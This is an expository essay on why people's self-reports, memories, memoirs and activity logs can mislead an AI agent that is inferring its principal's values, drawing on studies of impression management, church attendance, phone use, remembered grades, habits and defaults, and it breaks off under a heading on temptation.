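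People are more motivated to manage the impression they make when it affects something they want. The impression usually matters more if they are acting in public, depend on the audience, or expect to meet it again. People are also more motivated when they place more value on what they hope to get. In one study that Leary and Kowalski cite, people ingratiated themselves more with a job interviewer when there was more competition for the job. Motivation also rises when people think others see them less favorably than they would like, for instance after an embarrassing failure. Ana depends on her manager for her hours and sees him every week, so she has good reason to care what he thinks.

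The impression people try to make depends partly on how they see themselves and who they would like or hate to be. It also depends on their role, what the audience values, and what the audience already knows or might find out. In one experiment, Barry Schlenker gave people made-up scores for social sensitivity. Those who thought others knew their scores described themselves in line with those scores, while those who thought the scores were private described themselves favorably whatever they had scored. So a claim that the audience can check is usually safer to rely on.

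Leary and Kowalski stress that people can fit an account to its audience without being deceptive, because most people have plenty of true things to choose from. In one study they review, people who wanted to make an impression that didn't match their view of themselves preferred leaving things out to lying. An agent that only checks whether each sentence is true will miss these omissions. Every family dinner Ana posts about may have happened, but the posts could still leave out how often she spent dinner thinking about a promotion.

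Researchers often study these processes by changing one feature of a situation, such as whether answers are public, and comparing how people describe themselves. To study everyday life, Nezlek and Leary (2002) had participants describe their social interactions over a week and rate their self-presentational motives and concerns in each. Such ratings can miss habits that people don't notice. Leary and Kowalski give the example of employees who tuck in their shirts and smile as they enter the boss's office. They add that habits people form in public can carry over into private, so even a trace of what somebody did alone may partly reflect an audience's influence.

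### Deceiving others and deceiving oneself

Leary and Kowalski reserve the term "self-presentation" for what people show to others, but people can also believe their own flattering accounts. Paulhus (1984), in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, separated the two in questionnaire research. He used factor analysis, which finds groups of measures that rise and fall together, on existing scales meant to detect overly favorable self-descriptions. The scales fell into two groups, which he interpreted as self-deception and impression management. He then compared scores from people who answered anonymously with scores from people who answered publicly. He found that scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most in public, as expected if those scales measure attempts to impress others.

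Paulhus later developed a questionnaire of 40 statements, which people rate on a seven-point scale. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives a sample item from each half of the questionnaire. Agreeing with "I am a completely rational person" raises the score for self-deceptive enhancement, a sincerely held but inflated view of oneself. Denying "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" raises the score for impression management. Very few people can truthfully claim every minor virtue on the list, so someone who claims most of them is probably exaggerating.

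A high impression management score may come from a liar or from an unusually well-behaved person who really doesn't swear or gossip, and researchers have argued for decades about which is more common. *Dishonest responding or true virtue?* (2015) compared people's scores with their behavior in an anonymous task where they could cheat for money, and found that people with high scores cheated less.

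Uziel and Schmidt-Barad (2023), in *Impression management in daily life*, argue that the scale measures a kind of self-control that people use mainly around others. They texted 154 students three times a day for ten days to ask whether they were alone and how self-controlled they felt. High scorers reported more self-control in company than alone, while low scorers reported about the same in both. The difference for high scorers was only 0.11 on a five-point scale, and people who like to look good might also inflate their reports of self-control.

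Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, combined 41 samples totaling 8,980 people who completed a social desirability scale and played an economic game, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another. The researchers reasoned that high scorers should give less than others if the scales detect exaggeration, and more if the scales detect real virtue. The correlation between scores and giving was only 0.04. Lanz and colleagues conclude that the scales measure a mixture of exaggeration and virtue, and advise against using them. But we would also expect a correlation near zero if generous and selfish people exaggerate equally, so the result doesn't rule out that the scales detect exaggeration.

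These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish changes in one person from differences between people. An audience can raise everyone's score, as Paulhus found, even if the people who score highest in private are also the most honest. An agent would therefore gain little from giving Ana such a scale and trusting her other answers less if she scored high. It would learn more by comparing what she tells different people about the same subject.

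### Profiles checked against their owners

How much people distort the truth about themselves depends on what they are describing and how easily others could find out. In *Facebook Profiles Reflect Actual Personality, Not Self-Idealization*, Back and colleagues (2010) tested the common suspicion that profiles show an idealized person. They saved the profiles of 236 young people in the United States and Germany before mentioning that the study involved social media. Nine or ten research assistants looked at each profile and rated its owner's personality. The researchers compared these ratings with the owner's actual personality and with how the owner would ideally like to be. For the Americans, they measured actual personality by combining the owner's answers with those of four friends; for the Germans, they used two questionnaires that the owner filled in.

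People's ideals partly resemble their actual personalities, so the researchers also calculated how well ideals predicted the assistants' impressions after removing this overlap. The table gives both sets of correlations.

| Trait | Impression and actual personality | Impression and ideal self, with actual personality removed |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 0.01 |
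| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.11 |

All the correlations with actual personality were statistically significant except the one for neuroticism, and none in the last column were. Back and colleagues conclude that people use their profiles to express who they are. They suggest that friends help keep profiles accurate, because friends post on them and would notice a false one.

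The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The correlations measure whether the assistants put the owners in roughly the right order, so they would have been the same if every owner had made themselves look a little more outgoing. The German owners may also have flattered themselves in the questionnaires that served as the standard. Like Gosling's study of rooms, this one measured personality traits, not values.

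Toma, Hancock and Ellison made a stricter check in *Separating Fact From Fiction*, comparing the profiles of 80 online daters in New York with their measured height and weight and the ages on their driver's licenses. About six in ten had given an inaccurate weight, but the errors in the profiles were mostly small. Men lied more about their height and women about their weight, and people further from the average lied more. The daters' own ratings of their accuracy tended to match the measurements, which suggests that they knew when they were being inaccurate. They rated themselves least accurate in their photographs and most accurate about their relationships.

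This is roughly what Leary and Kowalski's model predicts. Toma and Hancock point out in *Looks and Lies* that online daters should be highly motivated to make a good impression, since a profile exists to attract partners and many of them will scrutinize it. Daters can also edit it as often as they like. But they hope to meet some of these readers, who will notice if a man who claims to be six feet tall is five foot six. A memoir has fewer such checks, because most of its readers will never meet the author's family.

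### Church attendance

Surveys of churchgoing give some of the best-known examples of people overstating what they do. Religion News Service's *How many Mormons are actually in church every week in the US* (2024) describes a 1990s study that used churches' own attendance figures and counts of cars in parking lots. The study found that half of the Christians who called themselves weekly attenders probably weren't.

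Presser and Stinson (1998) compared ways of asking people about church attendance. Claims of weekly attendance fell by about a third when people filled in the form themselves. They fell by about as much when an interviewer asked people to go through what they had done that day, as in a time diary, without singling out church. So people seem to overstate their attendance partly because an interviewer is listening and partly because the question singles out church.

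Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, used 2019 location data from the phones of over two million Americans. He counted a visit when a phone entered the grounds of one of about 480,000 places of worship, as he explains in Chicago Booth's *Fewer people are church regulars than claim to be*. By this measure, 5 percent attended weekly, compared with about 22 percent who say in surveys that they do.

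The true gap may be smaller than the phone data suggest, because a regular worshipper who leaves the phone at home one week in four will look like someone who skips one service in four. The researcher Lyman Stone has criticized the phone data, and Pope (2024), in *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance*, defends them while acknowledging that he and Stone agree on much of the paper. Phone data also measure presence, not devotion, so they would count a parent who came only to drive the children.

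Pope also found that 73 percent of people went at least once during the year on their religion's main day of worship, and he estimates that about 45 million go in a typical week. The 5 percent of Americans who go every week number at most 17 million, so most people at a typical week's services don't come every week. Many of those who overreport weekly attendance may still go fairly often. The phone data can't confirm this, because the survey answers Pope compared them with came from different people.

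### What a false report can show

Brenner and DeLamater (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Survey Self-Reports?*, argue that an overreport can be wrong about a person's behavior and still be evidence of their identity. People overreport even in web surveys, where there is no interviewer to impress. On Brenner and DeLamater's account, someone asked "How often do you exercise?" is partly answering whether they are the kind of person who exercises. A keen runner who was injured for most of the month may report four runs a week because she sees herself as someone who runs that often.

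To test this, they had students answer a web survey about exercise and then text updates on their activities for five days. They checked both against recreation facility records. The students overstated their exercise in the survey, but their texts were accurate when the instructions hadn't mentioned exercise. Being asked only to list their activities seems to have given them less reason to describe what sort of person they were.

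This fits Leary and Kowalski's point that people tend to present themselves as who they want to be, usually within the limits of what they think they can achieve. It also means that a false statement can still be useful to an agent. Suppose Ana says she goes to church every week, but her calendar and phone suggest she goes two Sundays in five. The agent shouldn't expect her to be there next Sunday. But if it is booking her a flight, it should avoid Sunday morning or ask her first, because she may care about going even though she often misses it.

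However, an identity is not quite the same as a value. Someone may think of themselves as a churchgoer because faith is important to them, or because their family has always gone to church. If faith matters to them, it should also influence choices outside church, such as where to send a child to school, and a survey answer about attendance can't show whether it does.

A flattering claim doesn't always reflect an identity the speaker wants. A man who adds an inch to his height in a dating profile may wish he were taller, or may only think that women prefer taller men. He would probably give his tailor the correct height. One way to tell whether a claim reflects a value the person holds, rather than a reward they expect, is to see whether they still make the claim to an audience that doesn't reward it.

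Imagine a congregation in which 95 percent of committed members tell the minister that faith is central to their lives, and 76 percent of uncommitted members say so too. Among their secular colleagues, 40 percent of the committed members say it, but only 5 percent of the uncommitted ones do. An agent that starts with a 50 percent estimate that its principal is committed should update as follows (all figures are invented):

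told the minister: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.76) ≈ 56 percent

told colleagues: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 89 percent

said nothing to colleagues: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39 percent

Professing religious faith is much stronger evidence of commitment in the office than in church. Silence about faith in the office is rather weak evidence against commitment, since plenty of committed people keep their faith to themselves there. An agent shouldn't conclude that somebody lacks a value just because they don't mention it to people who might disapprove.

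This also suggests a limit to how suspicious an agent should be. *Self Enhancement in Virtue Discounting* (Law, Wylie and colleagues, 2025) uses "virtue discounting" to describe the skepticism people often show toward public acts of virtue. Some skepticism is reasonable when an audience would reward the act whether or not the person cared, but publicity alone doesn't make an act insincere. If Ana tells her manager, in front of her colleagues, that she won't work on her son's birthday, her audience would prefer a different answer. Her agent should therefore take the statement as better evidence of what she values than the same sentence in her memoir.

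### Disagreement among readers

Even if people were completely candid, an agent would still have to work out which values their words express. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, studied how much readers agree about this. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and had 1,079 other participants each rate 30 posts. After completing a short training and passing a test on the nineteen Schwartz values, raters scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6.

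All the raters agreed that one post, which said that not all disabilities are visible, expressed concern for everyone's welfare and did not express tradition. Some also took the post as a reminder to be humble when judging strangers, but others saw little humility in it.

Across all posts, the average correlation between two people's rankings of the values in the same post was only 0.20, which understates how much they agreed. If two readers each see one value in a post, but different ones, they agree about the other seventeen, yet their correlation is −0.05. When both see no values, the correlation is undefined and the post drops out. Still, readers disagreed substantially on some of the values that matter most to a value model. For humility and caring, the average reader was about 1.6 points away from the average of the others.

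Part of the disagreement came from the readers' own values. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and personal security, readers who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. For example, an ambitious reader might see ambition in a post that others take as a complaint about work.

Epstein and colleagues then tried to predict how a particular person would interpret a post. They trained the language model GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts that readers largely agreed on. To adjust its answers to each reader, they asked each reader 25 short questions. They chose the questions by having 51 people rate the same 30 posts, then picking the combinations of post and value that best captured how those people differed.

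| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The trained model adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

People agreed with the personalized model more than with each other. Training on shared judgments raised the correlation by 0.13, and adjusting to the individual added another 0.04. The researchers tested the model on new posts but not on new people, so it might do less well for them. Newer language models might also start from a higher baseline than GPT-4o.

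The study's personalized model predicts what a reader will see in a post, but the study didn't ask the writers what they meant. Its predictions are useful for choosing which posts to show Ana, but they don't reveal what she values when she writes her own. If she posts that she worked twelve hours and still made it to the school play, one reader may see devotion to family and another may see pride in hard work. An agent that averages readers' opinions will learn how the post comes across, which is what it needs if Ana wants help rewording it so that it doesn't sound boastful to her sister. To find out why she wrote it, the agent would do better to look at what else she has said about that day, or ask her.

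## How memory alters the account a person gives of their life

If Ana's agent asks how many weekend shifts she took last year, she may answer honestly, with nobody to impress, and still be wrong. Some people remember a flattering version of events, as Paulhus's work on self-deception would predict. But people can also misjudge how often they do something simply because they have done it many times without counting. An agent that learns from what people say about their lives is mostly learning from what they remember, so it needs to know which kinds of memory are reliable.

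### Reported and logged phone use

Phones are useful for studying this because they record how much people use them. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies…*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined 106 results from studies that logged people's use of phones, social media and similar technology and also asked them about it. Sixty-six of these results compared the logs with people's reports of how much they used a device or service. The average correlation was 0.38, which means that differences in reported use accounted for only about 14 percent of the differences in logged use. The other 40 results used questionnaires about problematic use, such as using a phone too much, and their average correlation with logged use was only 0.25.

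The average report came within 5 percent of the average log in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so an agent can't correct for the error by assuming that everyone underestimates. Individuals were probably further off, because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate in a group average.

Self-reports can correlate strongly with behavior and still be inaccurate. In one unusual study of 45 people, participants reported an average of 73 minutes of device use while the logs recorded 4, but the correlation was 0.87, so people who reported more use did tend to use their devices more. Such reports would help a researcher compare people, but they are less helpful to an agent with one principal, which needs to know the amount.

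Parry and colleagues explain that people find it hard to recall things they do often and alongside other activities. Much phone use consists of brief glances that hardly anyone remembers individually. A weekend shift should be easier to remember, because it takes up most of a day and has a date. So phone use is probably close to the worst case for memory, and Ana's estimate of her shifts may be much more accurate than her estimate of her screen time.

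Later work found the same problem, but also that it depends on the question. *Measuring Smartphone Use* (Wenz, Keusch and Bach, 2024) compared a survey of 1,204 German smartphone users with tracking data from their phones. People reported using their phones for an average of 229 minutes a day, while the tracking software recorded 112. They seemed much better at reporting how many of 13 kinds of activity they used their phones for, with an average of 9.1 in the survey and 8.4 in the logs. But a typical person's answer still differed from their own log by two activities, and the average difference was three.

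Wenz and colleagues rightly do not treat the logs as the truth. The logs recorded only 15 percent of these people browsing websites on their phones, although the software had tracked most of them for over six weeks. The self-reported figure of 79 percent is surely closer to the truth. People can misjudge how long they spend on something and still know whether they do it.

### Reports made within the hour

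Asking people sooner after an event is one way to reduce errors of memory. Verbeij, Pouwels and colleagues (2022), in *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity*, asked 159 teenagers six times a day for three weeks how long they had just spent on Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp, while software on their phones logged the time. Even over such short recall periods, the teenagers reported about 14 minutes of use per hour when the logs showed 6. Teenagers who reported more use than others tended to have more logged use (a correlation of 0.44), but the reports tracked changes in each teenager's own use less closely (0.30).

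The researchers then tested whether this inaccuracy made the reports worse at predicting other things. At the same six times a day, the teenagers rated their self-esteem, their happiness and how close they felt to their friends. Verbeij and colleagues conclude that the reports predicted these outcomes about as well as the logs did. This was clearest for friendship. When teenagers used social media more than usual, they felt slightly closer to their friends, and the standardized effect was almost the same with reports (0.094) as with logs (0.096).

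The other results were less close. Teenagers who reported more use than their peers also reported being less happy, with an association of −0.24, compared with −0.07 for logged use. The difference wasn't significant after a correction for multiple tests, but a real difference of that size could easily go undetected in a sample of 159. The teenagers also reported the outcomes themselves, at the same time as their use. A teenager in a bad mood might rate their happiness lower and also feel they had wasted the whole hour on Instagram, which would make the reports of use look more predictive than they are.

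The researchers also grouped the teenagers by whether social media seemed to have a positive, negative or negligible effect on each of them. The table shows how often a teenager fell into the same group based on reports and on logs, alongside the rate expected by chance given the group sizes.

| Outcome | Reports and logs agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 56% | 55% |
| Happiness | 51% | 41% |
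| Closeness to friends | 78% | 52% |

This comparison is the most relevant one for an agent trying to understand one person, and for self-esteem the agreement was hardly better than chance. A report made in the moment can therefore be about as useful as a log for learning about teenagers on average, but the two are much less interchangeable for learning about a particular teenager. The log isn't necessarily the better measure when they disagree, because a teenager's self-esteem may have more to do with how long their time on Instagram felt than with how long it was.

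### Working backward from the present

People fill the gaps that forgetting leaves, often without noticing, which makes forgetting harder to deal with. Koriat, Goldsmith and Pansky (2000) review research in a tradition that goes back to Frederic Bartlett's work in 1932. Researchers in this tradition treat remembering as reconstructing the past, and they judge a memory by how well it fits what happened rather than by how much a person can recall.

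In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people reconstruct what they used to be like by starting from what they are like now, which they know best, and asking whether they are likely to have changed. To answer, they rely on an implicit theory, an assumption they may never have put into words about which traits last and which change. Somebody who thinks political views are stable, for example, will remember holding roughly their present views twenty years ago, while a belief that people mellow with age will lead somebody to remember being more hot-headed than they were.

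Memory can exaggerate change as well as stability. In one experiment Ross described, students rated their study skills and then took a course that didn't improve their grades. Afterward, they recalled their original ratings as lower than they had been. They expected the course to help, and remembering a worse start let them believe it had. Students on the waiting list, who had no reason to expect improvement, didn't make this mistake.

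Ross accepted that people apply such theories only under certain conditions, but *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection* points out that he didn't explore what those conditions are. The paper studies what Romanians remember of their political and economic past to see whether theories that people use when their circumstances have stayed similar also apply when those circumstances have changed. This matters to an agent whose principal has emigrated or lost a spouse, since the principal may have a different idea of how much they have changed.

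Martin Conway, another psychologist, gave current goals a larger role, arguing that they affect which memories come to mind and how a person fits them together. In his account, memories have to match what happened to be useful, but they also have to cohere with the person's goals and view of themselves, and these two demands can conflict. If Ana is trying to cut back on work, she may readily remember the school play she missed. If she is preparing to ask for a promotion, she may remember the Saturday she saved the company's biggest order. Both memories could be accurate, but an agent that heard only one would get a lopsided impression of her.

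Memories that shift to match a person's present views are a less accurate record of the past. This may be less of a problem for an agent than for a historian, because the agent needs to know what its principal values now. If Ana has come to care more about her family and therefore remembers always having put them first, her memory is wrong, but her agent would still learn something true from it about what she values now.

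But it would also wrongly learn that she has held this value for decades. An agent that believed her would be too slow to notice if she changed again. Comparing what people said at different times, as Vecchione and colleagues did, is a better way to find out how stable their values are than asking them whether they have changed. A memoir's account of the past is also shaped by its author's values at the time of writing, so if Ana finished hers six years ago, it reflects what mattered to her then.

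### Remembered grades

Researchers can seldom check what people remember of their lives, but they can check remembered grades against school records. In *Accuracy and Distortion in Memory for High School Grades* (1996), the psychologist Harry Bahrick and colleagues did this for 3,220 grades recalled by 99 college students. Accuracy fell with each letter grade, from 89 percent for As to 29 percent for Ds. When the students were wrong, they mostly remembered the grade as higher than it was.

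Some of the flattering errors people make when recalling their grades could arise without vanity. Someone who earned thirty As and two Ds and has forgotten them all can do well by guessing A each time. They will be right about every A and wrong about both Ds, and both errors will be flattering. The researchers give this kind of inference as one of two reasons why good students recall their grades more accurately. The other is that people think about pleasant things more often and so remember them better. The grading scale also matters, because an A can't be inflated, while a forgotten D can be misremembered as any of three higher grades.

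Still, the researchers attribute the distortions themselves to people reconstructing the past in a positive direction. A follow-up study, *Fifty Years of Memory of College Grades* (Bahrick, Hall and Da Costa, 2008), supports a theory in which forgetting and distorting are largely separate. The memory of a particular grade fades first. People then fill the gap from a general sense of how they did, and most choose something more gratifying than the truth. The results conflict with the idea that pleasant false memories push out unpleasant true ones.

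If this theory is right, an agent should worry most about flattering errors where a person has forgotten the details. The theory also suggests that accuracy need not fall steadily over time. An earlier study, *Reconstructive processing of memory content for high versus low test scores and grades* by Bahrick, Hall and Dunlosky (1993), checked the test scores and mathematics grades that 494 people reported, and found that accuracy fell for two years and then leveled off.

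### Remembered generosity

People's values show up in what they choose to do. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) tested how people remember choices that reflect badly on them. Participants made five decisions about how to split money with anonymous strangers. After an unrelated task, the researchers unexpectedly asked them what share they had given on average, and paid them for accurate answers. In the last four of the five experiments, participants had also said what share they thought was fair to give.

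People who gave less than they considered fair tended to remember giving more than they had. People who met their own standard showed no such bias, even if they had given very little. The table shows the average exaggeration among people who fell short, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Experiment | People who fell short of their standard | Exaggeration (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, free choice | 69 | 0.54 |
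| Online, free choice, stronger reward for accuracy | 143 | 0.30 |
| Online, free choice | 231 | 0.40 |
| Online, forced choice, felt responsible | 79 | 0.50 |
| Online, forced choice, felt no responsibility | 138 | 0.05 |

If these people had simply forgotten what they gave and assumed they had been fair, much like a student guessing A, then people who gave more than they thought fair should have remembered giving less, but they didn't. In a further test, the researchers forced a new group to enter exactly the amounts that earlier participants had chosen, and told them they weren't responsible for the result. Among those who fell short of their own standard, only the ones who felt responsible anyway exaggerated how much they had given. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that those who felt responsible may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, because the researchers couldn't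 assign people to feel responsible.

Some participants may instead have remembered correctly and lied, giving up a little money to look better. Carlson and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the choices were anonymous and participants' scores for social desirability had little or no effect on what they reported. The second reason is weak, because such scales seem to be a poor measure of honesty. The bias was also far from universal, since more than half of the people who fell short in the experiment with the stronger reward made no error.

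The team replicated the finding, but a similar experiment by Saucet and Villeval (2019) reached a different conclusion. They found that people remembered their altruistic choices better than their selfish ones, and that this difference disappeared when a computer made the choices, but they found no clear evidence that people inflated the amounts. Both teams found that people remember their own generosity selectively or favorably when they are responsible for it, but they disagree on whether people misremember the amounts. A related claim is also disputed. Carlson and colleagues cite one team that found that people remember a story less well after imagining themselves cheating in it, and another whose work casts doubt on this effect.

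If the effect is real, a flattering memory can be weak evidence of a standard the person holds, much like an overstated claim of churchgoing. If Ana remembers turning down more weekend shifts than she did, she may think she should have turned down more. Someone who saw nothing wrong with working weekends would have less reason to misremember in that direction.

### What a memoir adds to memory

A memoir has all of these weaknesses and several more, because its author decides what to do with the memories. The most obvious is that the author has to leave things out, and memory has already favored some periods over others. When people recall important events, a disproportionate number come from adolescence and early adulthood. A value model drawn from a sixty-year-old's memoir could therefore have plenty of evidence about who they were at twenty but little about who they were at fifty.

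Hindsight also changes what events seem to mean. In his *Confessions*, Saint Augustine describes how he and some other boys stole pears from a neighbor's tree when he was sixteen and threw most of them to the pigs. Writing in middle age, as a bishop, he attributed the theft to a love of wrongdoing for its own sake, though at sixteen he might have said they were bored.

Genre also shapes the account. Readers expect a life story to lead somewhere, so an author is tempted to present a series of jobs as a calling, or a bad year as a turning point. Augustine's *Confessions*, for example, is the story of a conversion, so he has to present himself as a sinner in the early chapters.

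Authors may also want to justify themselves. In his *Confessions*, Rousseau admits that as a young servant he stole a ribbon and blamed a maid called Marion, who probably lost her position because of it. He says the wish to unburden himself of this had much to do with his decision to write the book. He also explains that he accused Marion because he was fond of her and she was on his mind. This explanation makes him look much better, even if the confession is honest.

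Yet a memoir is also evidence of what its author thinks matters, because limited space forces them to rank the events of their life. That ranking may not reflect what happened most often. A log of Augustine's youth would list the theft of a few worthless pears, if it mentioned the theft at all. Only his memoir shows that he was still thinking about it decades later.

A memoir can also give the reasons for what a person did. Mary Seacole, the Jamaican-born woman who looked after British soldiers in the Crimean War, wrote about a dying man who mistook her for a member of his family. She didn't correct him, because she thought the mistake comforted him. A recording of the scene would show only that she said nothing, which a tired or indifferent nurse might also have done. Her reason connects her silence to a value that could guide her other acts, such as putting a patient's comfort ahead of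 strict truthfulness.

Ana's log has the same gap, since it doesn't show what her wages were for. A sentence in her memoir saying that she worked Saturdays to pay school fees the year her son changed schools could explain more than another eighty log entries. She might have thought of that reason only later, but her agent can check it against the dates of her shifts and the school's invoices. Without her account, the agent would have had no reason to look for the invoices.

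### Predicting the other half of a memoir

In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) tested how much a language model can learn about someone from a memoir. The study split each of 14 historical figures' autobiographies, including those of Augustine, Rousseau and Seacole, in half by chapter. Software used one half to build a description of the author, and a model then had to predict how the author would respond to situations from the other half.

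The software first uses a fixed list of 46 verbs and phrases to extract short statements, such as that the author "values craft over speed". Language models then turn these into a description of about 5,000 words. It includes principles the author seems to live by, an account of their values and beliefs, and predictions of how they will behave, with warnings about when each prediction doesn't apply.

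To make the test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, read passages from the hidden half and wrote 39 questions per author. The same model then answered the questions, with different amounts of information about the author. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI compared each answer with the original passage and scored it from 1 to 5:

- 1: the model refuses to answer or is completely off the point
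- 2: the prediction is wrong
- 3: the prediction is about the right kind of behavior but has the wrong outcome
- 4: the general direction is right
- 5: the specific outcome is right

Models already know famous people from their training, so the most informative results are for the nine authors whom Haiku knew little about.

| What the model had besides the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.55 |
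| The description | 2.23 |
| A list of facts extracted from half the memoir | 2.35 |
| The facts and the description | 2.44 |
| Half the memoir itself | 2.46 |

The scores improved for all nine authors, so half a memoir helps predict the rest. The description, though much shorter than the text, produced about three-quarters of the improvement that the text did. Gulaya separately tested Benjamin Franklin, as an example of someone the model had a lot of information about, and the description lowered the average score from 3.77 to 3.37.

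One of the best answers concerned Philip Gilbert Hamerton, an English writer who found that he couldn't follow spoken French after years of studying it. The model was asked what he would do about it. Given only half the memoir, it responded that the text didn't mention this. Given the description as well, it cited an earlier episode in which Hamerton was humiliated after falsely claiming he could swim, and resolved to become an expert swimmer. It predicted that he would practice French with the same discipline. In the hidden half, he resolves to learn French all over again.

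Most answers were not like this. The average score of 2.44 falls between a wrong prediction and one that gets only the kind of behavior right. When the model received the facts and the description, a third of its answers rose from 1 (a refusal or an answer that missed the point) to 2 (a wrong prediction). Only about 7 percent rose to a 4 or 5. The share of hedged answers fell from 41 percent to under 1 percent. Gulaya counts this as a benefit, but it could be a serious fault in an agent. A model that is usually wrong about what its principal would do should hedge, so that it asks when it needs to.

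Some of the improvement also had nothing to do with the individual. A randomly chosen description of a different author raised scores by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.35 for the correct one. People who write autobiographies apparently have enough in common for another author's description to help somewhat.

### What the scores measure

Gulaya developed Base Layer, the software that writes the descriptions, and so has an interest in the result. The paper does include unfavorable findings, such as the decline for Franklin and three authors for whom a competing system did better. A more serious concern is that language models wrote the descriptions, questions and answers, then graded the answers, and no human checked a sample of the grades. When Gulaya repeated part of the test for three authors with other models writing and answering the questions, the description still helped in most cases.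 But different models may rate the same kinds of answers highly.

The grading was unreliable when the model admitted ignorance. When asked how Seacole would treat the delirious patient, the model said the facts it had didn't cover this, and the five graders scored that answer 5, 2, 3, 3 and 1. So part of the difference between conditions depends on how much credit the graders gave for such admissions.

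Some questions also weren't about the author's values. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, for example, was a soldier who wrote about serving under Cortés, the Spanish commander in Mexico. One question on his writing was how Cortés would react when someone offered to help him up a flight of steps. A model can answer correctly by learning how Díaz portrayed Cortés, without learning what Díaz cared about.

The test's largest limit is that its evidence and answers come from the same book. Hamerton chose to tell both the swimming story and the French story, and in both he turns an embarrassment into an achievement. He may really have been like that, or he may have liked to see himself that way and left out the things he gave up on. A model earns full marks for predicting the pattern in either case, so the test measures how faithfully the model captures the person in the book. Gulaya acknowledges that people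 choose how to present themselves in autobiographies, and that neither the software nor the scoring can correct for this.

Gulaya summarizes the experiment in a post, *AI that represents you can’t be neutral*. A reader raised the related objection that autobiographies are usually written late and all at once, so the first chapters already reflect how things turned out. The reader thought diaries would be better, though people who keep one for years are also unusual. Gulaya largely agreed and suggested trying emails, messages and transcribed conversations as well.

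It would be more informative to have a model make predictions from the memoir and check them against other sources. Many memoirists also left letters and account books, and some appear in other people's diaries. If a model given only Hamerton's memoir could predict what he spent his money on, or which projects he abandoned, that would be evidence that the memoir reveals how he lived as well as how he wanted readers to remember him.

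## What activity logs record besides values

Checking a memoir against its author's account books works only if the entries reflect what the author cared about, and often they don't. Sen argued that a choice shows a preference only if we assume something about the person's options and motives. Researchers have since measured how often those assumptions fail in everyday life, and the failures are common enough to mislead an agent that learns from a log.

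### Habit

For *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave students at Texas A&M University watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. The researchers counted a behavior as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35 percent of behaviors in a study of 70 students, who listed one behavior an hour, and 43 percent in a second study of 209 students, who listed everything they were doing.

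In the first study, the students were thinking about something unrelated to what they were doing during 60 percent of their habits, but during only 29 percent of their other behaviors. In the second study, the figures were 51 and 36 percent.

This definition of a habit also covers things a person decides afresh to do every morning. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked about habit more directly in *How habitual is everyday life?* Six times a day for a week, 105 people in Britain and Australia reported what they were doing and how far habit had prompted it. By their own account, habit prompted 65 percent of the behaviors, though people may not be good at judging what prompts them. Habit helped them carry out 88 percent, but that figure matters less to an agent, because someone can decide to visit their mother and then drive there out of habit.

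Most of these habits served the person's aims. Rebar and colleagues found that 76 percent of behaviors matched what people intended, and 46 percent were both intended and prompted by habit, according to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025). About 19 percent were habitual but unintended. An agent that ignored every routine act to exclude these would also lose a lot of good evidence.

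Habits are most misleading as evidence of what people value when they continue after the reason for them is gone. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave moviegoers free popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. Everyone disliked the stale popcorn. People who rarely ate popcorn at the movies ate 30 percentage points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. People with a strong popcorn habit ate about 63 percent of the box either way. They ate perhaps 10 points less when it was stale, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers ran the same test in a meeting room with music videos, people with the strong habit ate 23 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh.

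So Ana's behavior in an unfamiliar place can be better evidence of what she wants than another year of her behavior at home.

### Money and defaults

A household may buy toilet paper in small packs because it is short of money rather than because it prefers them. Orhun and Palazzolo (2019), in *Frugality Is Hard to Afford*, studied toilet paper purchases by more than 100,000 American households. Poorer households made less use of bulk packs and sales, which save money over time but require spending more upfront. They used both more at times of the month when they had more cash, so a shortage of money explains at least some of their small-pack purchases. A household may also buy a small pack because the shop has nothing larger in stock, which a receipt wouldn't show.

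People also tend to keep the default option on a form. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their organ donor status. When the default was not to donate, 42 percent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 percent when the default was to donate and 79 percent when there was no default.

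These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a default would mislead an agent that took an empty donor record as a refusal. Of every 100 people whose default was not to donate, 58 stayed off the register. If the 42 who signed up would also have said yes without a default, then 37 of those 58 (79 minus 42) would have agreed if they had been made to choose, and the agent would be wrong about almost two-thirds of the 58. Changing a default takes some effort, so a changed default is much better evidence. The choice was hypothetical, though, and some people may have formed a view about donating only because they were asked for one.

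### Temptation

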